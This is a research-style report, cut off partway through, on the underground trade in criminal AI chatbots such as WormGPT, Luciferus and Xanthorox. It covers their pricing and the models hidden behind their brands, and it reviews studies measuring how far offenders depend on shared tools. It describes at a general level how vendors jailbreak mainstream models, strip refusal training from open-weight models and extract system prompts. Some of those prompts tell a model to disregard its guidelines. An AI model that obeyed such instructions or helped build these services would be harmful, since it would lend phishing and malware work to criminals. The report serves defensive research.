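# Criminal AI Services and the Shared Tools of Many Offenders

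## What criminal AI services sell and who buys them

A criminal AI service is an AI product, or access to one, that a vendor sells for use in crime. The trade began in 2023, soon after chatbots became familiar to the public. It follows the model of an older underground economy, in which specialists rent out malicious software and fraudulent web pages to people who cannot make their own. Buyers typically pay monthly, often in cryptocurrency, and use the product through a website or a bot on the messaging app Telegram.

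Criminal AI services are usually built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions and write code from a description. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models further to refuse certain requests, such as those for malware (software that damages or takes over a computer). This training is imperfect, and an input that gets a model to answer a request it has learned to refuse is called a jailbreak. Criminals who do not want to rely on jailbreaks can use "uncensored" models or models that other criminals have built for criminal use, according to Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*.

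Most uncensored models are made from open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Someone who runs such a model on a rented server can remove the refusal training, and no company sees the requests or can close the account. A wrapper is a service that passes its buyers' requests to a model someone else runs, often with added instructions, and shows the answers under its own brand. Many of these products are used for phishing, which means tricking people through a message or web page into giving up a login, a payment or access to an account.

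### Three kinds of product

The best-known criminal AI service is the unrestricted chatbot. On 24 August 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos found an advertisement for one, Luciferus, on the Russian-language crime forum Exploit, at $35 to $75 a month. Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* calls Luciferus "uncensored", meaning that it lacks the typical guardrails. Prices elsewhere range from almost nothing to a few hundred dollars. *Weaponized AI* (2026), a survey by the security company Trellix of underground listings from the first half of the year, includes MessiahGPT, which gives away 50 questions and then charges from $8 a month, and APEX AI at $100.

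The second kind is access to a mainstream model at a discount, through a stolen account or a reseller. Trellix found a dealer on Exploit whose automated bot buys session cookies for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A session cookie is a small file that keeps a browser logged in, and anyone who copies it can use the account. The dealer pays suppliers $35 for a session on the most expensive Claude plan with at least half its allowance left, and 50 cents for a nearly exhausted one on the cheapest plan. Users pay more than these wholesale prices. CheapAI, a retail service in the same survey, relays requests to the official models for what it claims is 65% below the official price. It adds no filters of its own, but the models are still trained to refuse some requests, so some buyers will pay for accounts with fewer restrictions. ReliaQuest, a security company that follows the same forums, describes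 sellers offering credentials from the "trusted" tiers, where the model refuses less and the user is less likely to be banned.

Other products also run on stolen access. The security firm Bitsight tracked 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes one of the firm's finds, an automated hacking tool called MONST3R-AI. The buyer pastes in stolen API keys (passwords that let a program call another company's model), sets a spending cap and supplies a list of targets. The seller hosts no model, and the keys' owner pays for the usage. The seller's dashboard showed 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

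The third kind of service is the fraud kit, a ready-made set of tools for one type of crime, with AI as a component. EvilTokens, which appeared on Telegram in February 2026, cost $1,500 up front plus a recurring $500 fee, according to ITPro's *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service*. Buyers got phishing pages, AI-written lures and a chatbot that searched a victim's stolen inbox for chances to commit fraud.

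Trellix concludes that criminals are actively using services of this sort. However, its researchers mostly observed trade: price tiers, updates, a customer review, a support dispute, and buyers answering the APEX AI advertisement within a day. This is good evidence of a market but weaker evidence of harm to victims.

### WormGPT and its namesakes

WormGPT was the first criminal chatbot to become widely known. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says it emerged in July 2023. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review of the market at the end of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro, puts the launch in March 2023. WormGPT's core developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, sold licences for 500 to 5,000 euros on HackForums, an English-language forum. He presented the chatbot there as an alternative to ChatGPT for people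 who wanted to do illegal things.

He did not hold that position for long. In an interview with Krebs on Security (2023) that August, he said he had begun to block subjects including ransomware and financial crime, and wanted people to see the product as uncensored rather than criminal. On the forums, he still told prospective buyers that it would write malware most antivirus programs would miss. He also conceded that anyone who tested WormGPT would find it no different from other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with a jailbreak, though he thought its large dataset set it apart. According to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market overview by the security company Rapid7, he shut the service down the same month. Unit 42 reports that he cited bad publicity as the reason.

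The publicity had made the WormGPT name valuable, and other sellers began using it. Advertisements for a "WormGPT 4" began around 27 September 2025, at $50 a month, $175 a year or $220 for permanent access. Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots using the name, along with a website. The website's operators say they have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a claim the two researchers were still checking. They consider it very unlikely that any of these services descends from the original WormGPT, and Rapid7 reports that the variants it covers share no code with the original. A separate brand, Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month, reportedly grew out of a failed partnership with one of the groups using the WormGPT name.

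Whether the trade is growing depends on the measure. CSO Online (2026) reported that the security company Halcyon counted 38 posts offering AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, across Telegram channels, 20 forums and five underground markets. Bitsight later measured discussion instead of offers. It found that talk of AI grew by 45% between February and August 2026, but mentions of branded criminal chatbots such as WormGPT fell by 8.7%. Over the same period, talk of jailbreaks rose by roughly three quarters and mentions of open-weight models rose sharply, so interest seems to have moved from the brands to other ways of getting a model that will comply with criminal requests.

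### From advertisement to use

Luciferus, for example, was sold on a hacking forum by "Optimus_Prime", who had opened his account on 18 April 2026 and written 21 posts. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* describes his offer as a system with no moral or ethical restrictions, running on his own model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The tiers are Inquisitor at $35 a month, Archdevil at $55 and Prince of Darkness at $75, with a private model for a negotiated price. The website instead lists Junior, Middle and Pro tiers at $22, $34.75 and $47.14, and doesn't mention the private model. Sophos noticed the discrepancy and could not explain it.

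Services of this kind are easy to pay for. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes a competitor, Kriminal.ai, which appears in Google search results, publicly lists five price tiers and takes cryptocurrency through a checkout that imitates that of the payment company Stripe.

The buyer then types a request. Sophos asked the Junior tier of Luciferus for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer. Luciferus returned an explanation in Russian, followed by source code. The researchers did not run the code, so their test shows that Luciferus will answer a direct request for malware, but not whether the malware works. They could not verify the claims about the model, privacy or performance. They suspect, with low confidence, that Luciferus uses an open-weight model from Alibaba.

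The same gap between advertisement and test runs through the market:

| Service | Price per month | What the seller claims | What researchers established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luciferus | $22 to $75 | Own model, no restrictions | Answered one malware request; code not run (Help Net Security) |
| MessiahGPT | From $8 | Model trained from scratch with no ethical limits | The site is live; technical claims unverifiable (Trellix) |
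| WormGPT 4 | $50 | AI without boundaries | Wrote a file-encrypting script and a ransom note (Unit 42) |
| APEX AI | $100 | A full attack plan from one web address | Performance unverifiable; the seller released one demonstration program (Trellix) |
| Xanthorox | $300 | Uncensored model on the vendor's own machines | Evidence points to a mainstream provider's model instead (Ciancaglini and Sancho) |

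Even when the product works, it gives the Luciferus buyer only text and code. To make any money, the buyer still has to find victims and get the message or malware to them. A chatbot may not help much with finding victims. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo found that Xanthorox had no internet access and so could not research companies or people. When Unit 42 tested KawaiiGPT, a free chatbot of the same type, it produced a ransom note with payment instructions, but the user would still have to break into the target's system, which is most of the work in a ransomware attack. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said in CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’* that most malware written by language models was also easy to detect in his company's internal tests.

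A kit handles more of the work. Help Net Security's *EvilTokens ramps up device code phishing targeting Microsoft 365 users* (2026) reports that EvilTokens provides decoy pages, optional hosting and automated handling of stolen logins. ITPro adds that tools for sending the emails cost extra each month. None of the extras on ITPro's list moves money, but a criminal can go to another kind of seller to cash out. Rapid7 describes services that use fake selfies and synthetic video to defeat identity checks at banks and payment firms and open accounts for laundering the proceeds.

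### Paying for what is free

Much of what the chatbot vendors sell is available free. KawaiiGPT is on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Unit 42 often had it running in under five minutes. In July 2026, the security company behind ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) counted over 6,000 models labeled as having no guardrails on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models. Users had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days, though by no means all for crime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) had already counted over 11,000 uncensored models using a broader method, which traced how models were derived from other models and from harmful training data. It also found criminals on underground forums sharing ways to build cheap substitutes for the paid services.

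Many offenders use free options instead. Rapid7 finds that free tools and stolen accounts often remain the default at the lower end of the market. Skilled offenders have even less reason to subscribe, and Bitsight reports that they are moving to open-weight models on rented servers, sometimes removing the refusal training themselves.

That leaves beginners, who can get the files for free but do not know how to use them. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members asking each other for help with basic setup and, since January 2026, a growing number of posts seeking to hire people who can get AI working for someone else. A subscription removes the need for setup, and it may last longer than a free jailbreak, which stops working when the model's maker patches it. Piazza points out that the user does not need hacking vocabulary, because a plain question about how to find other computers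 on a network is enough to get a script. Quality may also matter, since Ciancaglini and Sancho judge that no uncensored model people can run at home matches the adapted Google model they believe is behind Xanthorox. These motives are inferences from advertisements, tests and forum threads, and buyers' own accounts of why they paid are scarce.

Some sellers make modest promises. In a Russian-language advertisement that Trellix translated, the seller of APEX AI warns that serious work takes skill with AI and that anyone who wants a finished virus from a single request should look elsewhere.

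Other vendors cheat their customers outright. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos told Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* that scammers often prey on would-be scammers, especially novices who depend on other people's scripts. Halcyon found that some operators using the WormGPT name collect payment and deliver nothing. Rapid7 describes "scam-of-the-month" services on Telegram that start at a few dozen dollars, though it says some of the minor brands do deliver an uncensored model. More commonly, the vendor delivers a working chatbot but passes off a wrapper around somebody else's model as its own. Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a study of four forums, recorded criminals' scepticism about WormGPT and its rival FraudGPT as early as 2023. None of these analysts estimates what share of services are outright frauds. Because some are, a count of advertisements, such as Halcyon's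 1,486, overstates the number of tools that offenders actually use.

Unlike independent criminals, buyers who do receive a working tool depend on the same vendor, and often on the same model and servers behind the vendor. Yet each buyer still chooses the victims, arranges the delivery and finds a way to collect the money, and those choices may make their crimes less alike. So it is an open question whether the harms that different buyers cause are correlated, meaning that they resemble one another in method and rise and fall together more than chance would produce. A second question is whether defenders can act against many offenders at once by removing, changing or watching what the buyers share.

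## The models, prompts and hosts behind the brand names

WormGPT and Luciferus have different vendors but may share some components. A criminal AI service usually has six layers. The brand is the name on the advertisement, and the interface is the website, Telegram bot or program where the buyer types a request. The instructions are text that the vendor attaches to each request, often including a jailbreak. The backend model writes the answer. Hosting covers the servers and platforms that keep the service online, and payment is the checkout that collects the cryptocurrency. Vendors seldom build every layer themselves. They copy some and rent others, so unconnected vendors can end up with the same model, host or checkout.

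A count of brands can therefore be misleading. A better measure is how many alternatives are in use at each layer and how evenly vendors are spread across them.

### The Malla study

The fullest count dates from 2023, so it describes an early stage of the market. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) published it in *Malla*, named after their short term for a malicious application of a language model. They used 145 keywords related to language models to collect 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. The listings run from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 12 October 2023. After filtering them with GPT-4 and checking the results by hand, the team found 25 relevant listings. These advertised 14 services from 11 vendors, one of whom had placed 11 of the 25.

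The researchers then tried to obtain the services, always asking for a free sample first. They got nine of the 14, two as free samples and seven by purchase. The vendor of DarkBERT became suspicious of their questions and refused to sell. The websites of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT promised to email access as soon as a payment cleared, but the researchers paid and received nothing. The technical results therefore don't cover WormGPT or FraudGPT, the two most famous names of 2023.

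A second collection came from Poe and FlowGPT, websites where anyone can publish a chatbot by choosing a model and writing instructions for it. A keyword search returned 749 projects, and a text classifier flagged 571 of them as suspicious. The researchers sent these projects requests for malware, phishing emails and phishing pages, three times each, and kept every project that gave at least one usable answer. That left 198 projects, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. Of these, 184 could produce malicious code, 80 could produce phishing emails and 31 could produce phishing pages. These projects were public and not for sale, so they are better evidence of how people build such tools than of what buyers pay for.

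The public projects' backend models were easy to identify because the hosting pages name them, but identifying the services' models took more work. The researchers received Evil-GPT and WolfGPT as source code, which called two older OpenAI models, Davinci-003 and Davinci-002. XXXGPT had a demonstration on Poe, whose page listed GPT-3.5, and the researchers traced BadGPT to GPT-3.5 by monitoring its network traffic. The evidence for DarkGPT, EscapeGPT and FreedomGPT was inconclusive. EscapeGPT's traffic, for example, included a field naming GPT-3.5 and another naming a jailbreak, but a vendor can write anything in such a field.

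To settle these three cases, Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which model had written a given response. They sent 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models, repeating each request six times at each of 21 randomness settings. Six attempts failed, leaving 15,114 responses. In tests on responses held back from training, the classifier was right about 87% of the time when it named a model (precision), and it correctly identified about 87% of each model's responses (recall). It attributed DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, an open-weight model. The classifier could only choose among the six candidates, so it would have mislabelled any service that ran on another model. But all three attributions agree with the earlier clues, which makes such an error unlikely.

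Seven services have a known backend. Three used GPT-3.5, two used Davinci-003, one used Davinci-002 and one used Luna. The other two services, CodeGPT and MakerGPT, were jailbreak prompts, which the vendors sold for ten of the forum's tokens.

### How many tools are really in use

The effective number of tools puts a figure on this kind of concentration. If s₁ is the share of users who rely on the first tool, s₂ the share who rely on the second, and so on, then

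N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

N equals the number of tools when all are equally popular, and is close to 1 when nearly everyone uses the same one, however many others exist. The sum in the denominator is the chance that two randomly chosen users have the same tool. Economists call this sum the Herfindahl index and use it to measure market concentration.

Of the 198 public projects, 174 ran on GPT-3.5, 14 on Claude-instant, 6 on GPT-4, 2 on Claude-2-100k and 2 on Pygmalion-13B, an open-weight model. The sum of the squared shares is

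(174² + 14² + 6² + 2² + 2²) / 198² = 30,516 / 39,204 ≈ 0.78

so N is about 1.3. The projects had 163 owners, 109 on Poe and 54 on FlowGPT, and between them these owners relied on the equivalent of 1.3 models. Two projects picked at random had a 78% chance of sharing one. The same calculation works for other layers:

| Layer of the public projects | Different alternatives | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
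| Instructions (jailbreak prompts) | 179 | 82 to 167 |
| Backend model | 5 | 1.3 |
| Company that made the model | 3 | 1.2 |
| Hosting platform | 2 | 1.9 |

The prompts vary far more than the models and hosts beneath them. Lin and colleagues found 127 different prompts on the pages of 143 projects. Another 55 projects hid theirs, and the researchers recovered 52 prompts from 54 of these by getting the chatbots to repeat their opening instructions. Three more prompts from the services bring the study's total to 182. The effective number is a range because these totals do not show whether the repeats all involved one popular prompt or many different ones. Even the low end probably exaggerates the variety, since prompts that differ only slightly in wording are counted separately. The prompts also had much in common with 744 jailbreaks that were already public, and the one behind EscapeGPT closely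 resembled a prompt on a jailbreak-sharing website.

Lin and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5, unlike the alternatives, had no limit on queries, and that more jailbreaks were available for it than for models such as GPT-4. These advantages may explain its dominance. Poe and FlowGPT also offered a limited choice of models, which may account for some of the concentration. The calculation also gives every project the same weight, regardless of how many people used it. Malicious projects on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses, against 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones, but there is no breakdown of this use by backend.

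The seven services with known backends have an effective number of 3.3 models but only 1.3 companies, because OpenAI made the models behind six of the seven. Which figure is relevant depends on the event. If a company retires one old model, only the services on that model lose it. If the company gets better at spotting criminal accounts, every service that uses any of its models is at risk.

Products that share a backend can still perform differently. Lin and colleagues sent the nine services 31 malicious requests, three times each, and measured how often the code in the answers compiled, meaning that a computer could translate it into a working program. EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, but their rates were 67%, 22% and 5%. The gap must come from what the vendors added to the model, such as the jailbreak, or from how they configured it. The two services on Davinci-003, which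 needed no jailbreak, had much closer rates of 65% and 57%.

The study also found that XXXGPT, WormGPT and FraudGPT sold through web shops that took cryptocurrency through either Sellix or BTCPay Server, and that one of the shop addresses listed for WormGPT is on the same host as FraudGPT's. Lin and colleagues traced two of WormGPT's own cryptocurrency addresses, which took in $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Nearly all of it, $26,783, came from 27 Bitcoin payments. The other 57 payments, in Ether, averaged $27, well below the advertised price of 109 euros a month, so they cannot all have been full subscriptions. Money was still arriving in September, after the developer had closed the service, and some of those buyers may have received as little as the researchers did for their own payment.

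### What runs behind the brands now

Brand names can also mislead because one name may cover several backends. Cato Networks (2025), a security company, investigated two Telegram chatbots that used the WormGPT name. Responses from one of them, keanu-WormGPT, showed that it ran on Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. The researchers later extracted its instructions, which told the model to ignore its guardrails. The other chatbot appeared in October 2024 and ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI, according to TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum*.

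Another WormGPT service contained Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model that the same French company released in 2023. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University identified the model, according to the Vedomosti newspaper article *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов*. The service falsely promised viruses that rewrite their own code to avoid detection. Oleg Skulkin of the security company BI.ZONE told the newspaper that vendors who claim to have their own model are usually selling a reworked open one.

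Sophos' researchers reached a similar view when they examined Luciferus. They suspect it uses an Alibaba model from the Qwen family. Their stronger, more general argument, reported in Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, is that few vendors are likely to have the expertise, data and computing power needed to train a new language model.

The evidence on Xanthorox, which supposedly runs on its developer's own servers, is much better. Sancho and colleagues asked the chatbot for its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text, and got it without any resistance. The prompt told the model to disregard all guidelines and moral limits, gave it the personality of a flirtatious woman, and described two tools. The model's additional training also seemed intended to remove refusals and instill the persona. The researchers found no sign of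 specialist criminal knowledge.

This was suspicious, because someone who controls an uncensored model has no need to jailbreak it. When the researchers asked what the underlying model was, Xanthorox repeatedly named Google's Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's machines. Language models often misidentify themselves, so these answers were weak evidence, but Google investigated and confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing its models.

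The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that Xanthorox ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini. The developer had connected them with free, open-source software, including two ready-made chat interfaces, LibreChat and Open WebUI. So he supplied the brand, the persona and the jailbreak, and took much of the rest from other people. Google disabled the accounts and projects it could link to the service, but because he had more than one backend, losing Gemini would not necessarily shut it down.

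Some users now put another layer between themselves and the model. The May issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes gateways, programs that pool many accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and offer them through a single connection. Google saw a China-linked espionage group using two gateways that are freely available on GitHub, and warns that others could use such programs to resell unauthorised access. A gateway makes it easy for a vendor to change the backend, but it is also another tool that otherwise unconnected vendors could share.

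### Why open-weight models may spread the foundations wider

Vendors now have a wider choice of capable models than in 2023, when they had few options apart from OpenAI. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Including repackaged copies, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen each account for roughly 30% of the collection, Google's Gemma for 10% and Mistral AI's models for 9%. These shares give an effective number of about five model families, compared with 1.2 companies for the projects in *Malla*.

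Uncensored models have also become easier to make. Until late 2025, removing a model's refusal training required some knowledge of the model's internal workings. A free tool called Heretic then reduced the job to a single command, and the output of new uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to about 338. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

These figures describe what is available, not what criminals use. Many kinds of people use files on Hugging Face, and the researchers classified the files with a language model without checking its accuracy against human judgement. Their closest evidence of actual use is a set of 1,643 GitHub applications that run on uncensored models. They classed a quarter of these as explicitly malicious. Use is more concentrated than supply in that one family of models, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications, mainly because it is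 available by default in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Dolphin's creator builds his models from other companies' open-weight models, so an application that runs on Dolphin can also depend on Mistral AI's work.

Distribution also depends on a few volunteers. Most people need a compressed copy of a model to run it on an ordinary computer, and these volunteers make most of the copies. The most prolific made 36% of the 8,164 copies that 10a Labs counted, and the top three made 52%. Based on the published shares, the copies are about as concentrated as if seven redistributors had each made an equal number, although there are at least 1,011 redistributors.

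*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the follow-up to *Malla*, found signs of the same spread in live services. It identified 98 uncensored models in 52 web applications. The most popular model appeared in 18 applications, and 79% of the applications offered more than one. However, most of the 52 sell erotic role-play, and only ten offer help with hacking or malicious code. Of the applications, 71% also included closed or conventionally restricted models such as GPT-4o, so open-weight models have added to the older dependencies without entirely replacing them.

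The direction of the change among criminal vendors is fairly clear, but its size is not, because nobody has repeated the *Malla* count on services sold in 2026. The three models identified recently, Mistral-7B, Qwen and Gemini, come from three different companies, but these are cases researchers happened to investigate, not a systematic sample.

### When a shared model matters

One could object that sharing a model means no more than sharing a programming language. Many malware writers use Python, but nobody would call it a common cause of their crimes. Of the 26 coding requests in the *Malla* advertisements that specified a language, 11 specified Python.

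The comparison with Python holds for some models but not others. No one can take Python away from its users, because each has a copy that keeps working whatever Python's developers do, and a new version changes nothing until the user installs it. A shared tool becomes a common cause when one event can make it fail, change or disappear for many users at once, and those users cannot quickly replace it.

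A service that depends on a model running on its maker's servers can fail when the maker withdraws that model. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT all stopped working after OpenAI withdrew the Davinci models in January 2024. Patching a jailbreak similarly affects every wrapper that relies on it.

An open-weight model is much more like Python. Triangle104, the second-largest redistributor, no longer has an account on Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its 936 repackaged models persist elsewhere. Three vendors who each run Mistral-7B on their own server would have an effective number of one, but Mistral AI could not stop them all. The effective number measures how much users share, so it has to be read together with who controls what they share.

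Subscribers are in a weaker position than the vendors. Someone who pays for Luciferus gets a login to the vendor's service, not the model's files. If that service goes down, every subscriber loses access at once, although Qwen itself remains available to anyone who can run it. Open-weight models may therefore shift dependence from a few large AI companies to many small vendors. This makes a market-wide disruption less likely but does little to protect the customers of any one brand.

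Even freely copied software can expose all its users to the same problem if they take their updates from one place. In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway to AI models, as part of a campaign that planted credential-stealing code in several popular projects. The victims were ordinary developers and companies, but a vendor of criminal AI services who had installed the same package would also have been exposed.

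Some users can switch models more easily than others. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of chat logs that offenders left behind, describes one person who gave up on a model that refused a request and moved to an uncensored one, which did the task. This offender barely depended on the first model. A vendor with a gateway and several backends may switch nearly as easily. Switching is harder for others, because a jailbreak that works on one model may fail on the next, and a vendor whose customers pay for answers of Gemini's quality cannot satisfy them with Mistral-7B.

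## How many offenders rely on the same tool

Even offenders who can switch tools easily may choose the same one. They can share a vendor, a mainstream model or a technique, and people often cite evidence of one as if it proved another. Subscribers to the same WormGPT service share a vendor. People with separate Claude accounts share a model, but no criminal seller connects them. People who follow the same forum tutorial share a technique, although they may use different models or no AI at all.

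Criminal chatbots have few known customers, while mainstream models are popular on crime forums. The clearest case of many offenders depending on one vendor is a phishing kit that uses little or no AI.

### Paying customers of criminal chatbots

Few user counts exist for criminal chatbots, and those are small. Positive Technologies and ITMO University, which identified Mistral-7B as the model behind one WormGPT service, also examined its accounts. About 200 of the more than 4,000 registered accounts, or roughly 5%, had a paid subscription, according to Vedomosti. The others may belong to curious visitors, researchers or people who registered twice. Oleg Skulkin of BI.ZONE puts the standard price of such services at $20 to $50 a month, so 200 subscribers would bring in $4,000 to $10,000 a month, which could support a small business.

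The other published figure is an estimate from the security company Group-IB (2026). Its white paper, also called *Weaponized AI*, identified at least three active vendors of unrestricted chatbots, with a combined customer base that "likely exceeds 1,000 users". Group-IB does not explain how it reached this figure or whether it counts only paying users. Its press release drops the word "likely" and credits the vendors with more than 1,000 users. If the estimate is right, the vendors average a few hundred customers each, which is consistent with the 200 at the WormGPT service.

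These numbers limit how much a shared vendor can connect offenders in general. Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 offenders subscribe to a criminal chatbot, split evenly among three vendors. Two randomly chosen subscribers have a one in three chance of sharing a vendor, but for two randomly chosen offenders the chance is about one in 7,500. The effective number of tools would be three, but that figure would describe only the 2% of offenders who subscribe.

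### Brand names in forum threads

Because customer lists are so rare, researchers usually study what people write on forums. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist at the Université de Montréal, did this with colleagues from Deakin University and Flare Systems, a company that monitors cybercrime forums, in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026). They searched Flare's archive for discussions of AI and its malicious uses between 1 January and 31 July 2025 and found 12,707 threads. After excluding threads on AI pornography, automated cryptocurrency investment and bare lists of free tools, they kept 163, with 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. The forums range from beginners' boards to communities that admit members only by invitation or after vetting.

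Fifty of the threads discussed criminal AI products and named 27 different ones. WormGPT appeared in 13 threads (26%), FraudGPT in nine (18%) and DarkGPT in eight (16%). ChaosGPT, GhostGPT and SpamGPT appeared in three each, and the other 21 appeared once or twice.

Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* gives these percentages as shares of all product mentions, which would make the effective number of brands about seven. They are in fact shares of the 50 threads, and one thread can name several products. The counts themselves give a higher number. If each of the 21 minor products had one mention, there would be 60 mentions in total, and

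N = 60² / (13² + 9² + 8² + 3 × 3² + 21 × 1²) = 3,600 / 362 ≈ 10

If each had two mentions, N would be about 15. So although one name clearly led, the discussion was as varied as if 10 to 15 brands had been equally popular.

A mention is also poor evidence of use. In the threads that Dupont and colleagues quote, one person asks whether anyone has tried FraudGPT yet. Another has read news reports about GhostGPT and wonders whether it exists. A third warns that FraudGPT, MalGPT and WormGPT are scams. Posts like these raise a brand's count without adding users. The count also combines the various WormGPT services. Dupont told Help Net Security that "advertising does not mean adoption", and he and his colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the stage of experimental curiosity in the first half of 2025.

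The same data allow a rough comparison with mainstream products. Sixty-one threads discussed legally available tools. ChatGPT appeared in 32, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12 and Grok in 11. The ten most common tools have an effective number of about 5.6. Including tools outside the top ten would raise this figure somewhat, but discussion of mainstream tools was probably still more concentrated than discussion of criminal brands.

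### What forum members adopted

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a much larger study led from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) looked for signs of actual adoption in CrimeBB, a research archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They searched for terms such as "LLM", "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it). Whenever a post, thread title or board name matched, they took the whole thread, which gave them 808,526 threads, many of them older than today's chatbots. They kept the 97,895 that began between 1 November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 10 December 2025.

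The researchers then chose 3,203 threads for close analysis. They drew 300 at random, spread across dates and forums, and another 300 from groups of similar threads that a clustering program had formed. They also used a language model on their own machine to label every thread, and kept the 2,603 that it linked to vibe coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

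About a fifth of the threads the model selected were irrelevant. The rest were long and detailed but gave a misleading impression of what forum members were doing, because the model had found what the researchers told it to look for. The random samples showed that other uses of AI, which the model's selection missed entirely, were far more common. Relying on the model alone would have greatly exaggerated how common vibe coding was.

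Hughes and colleagues use the term "Dark AI" for chatbots that vendors advertise as unrestricted and often as specially trained for crime. Developers promoted new ones on most of the major forums until late 2024, but discussion of them had been falling since early that year, and talk of jailbreaking mainstream models largely replaced it. WormGPT appeared in fewer than 25 threads at every point on the researchers' timeline, while ChatGPT had the highest average of the products they tracked.

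Even when Dark AI was popular, people mostly asked for free access or speculated about the future of hacking. The researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used these products successfully to learn skills or build working tools. They interpret much of the interest as a shared pastime, comparable to buying hacking gadgets. In 2024, people who said they were the developers of one such chatbot said that a jailbroken ChatGPT would do just as well, as WormGPT's creator had conceded a year earlier.

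The AI tools that forum members adopted were mostly mainstream. Some members used ordinary chatbots for general programming, often in their day jobs or on legal hobby projects. Others mass-produced text for websites that earn advertising money, ran social media bots or wrote messages for romance scams. Sellers did a lively trade in resold chatbot accounts for people who kept hitting their usage limits. But beginners who wanted to commit technical crimes still tended to prefer ready-made scripts, which forum members sell or give away, to code that they would have to work to get from a model and then fix.

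These scripts are an example of convergence on a technique, and they were common long before ChatGPT. AI has added similar techniques. One post from 2024 gives step-by-step instructions for producing e-books with ChatGPT, from choosing a fashionable subject to adding the graphics. Everyone who follows this free tutorial will make a similar product, but its author has no control over them once they have read it, and they could carry out the same steps with another chatbot.

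The posts Group-IB found that contained or sold jailbreak prompts were strongly concentrated on one company's models. Of these posts, 251 concerned ChatGPT or other OpenAI models, and no other category had more than 58. But the count goes back to January 2021, so it includes a period when OpenAI had few rivals, and Group-IB warns that it may contain duplicates.

### The move to Claude in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and closely read 575 threads from the new sample. If the older part of the collection did not change, the last seven months contributed about 77,000 threads, nearly as many as the three years before. The search terms catch any mention of a product such as Claude or Gemini, so the increase reflects discussion of AI rather than its use in crime.

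The main change was that forum members began using Claude en masse for vibe coding in January 2026, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Forum members overwhelmingly used it for the ordinary programming that an illegal business needs, and seldom for code specific to cybercrime. Experienced people benefited most, while newcomers complained that they got nothing useful from it. Jailbreaks remained in demand and became more elaborate because the models' refusals still slowed people down.

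This is the best evidence that offenders are converging on one AI product. But Hughes and colleagues do not estimate what share of forum members use Claude, so it is not possible to calculate an effective number. Someone who wants help with ordinary code can often get it from a normal account without a jailbreak, so the trend does not mean that a criminal vendor is gaining customers. Others look for a reseller, and the researchers saw a marked increase in scams that offered fake access to Claude or fake upgrades to its most expensive plan.

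### Posts on Dread and advertisements on Russian forums

A study of Dread, one of the largest English-language discussion forums on the dark web, supports the finding that mainstream products dominate. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from 50,761 accounts, dated February 2018 to January 2026. They come from nine Dread communities that cover hacking, stolen cards, forged documents, money laundering and other parts of the fraud business.

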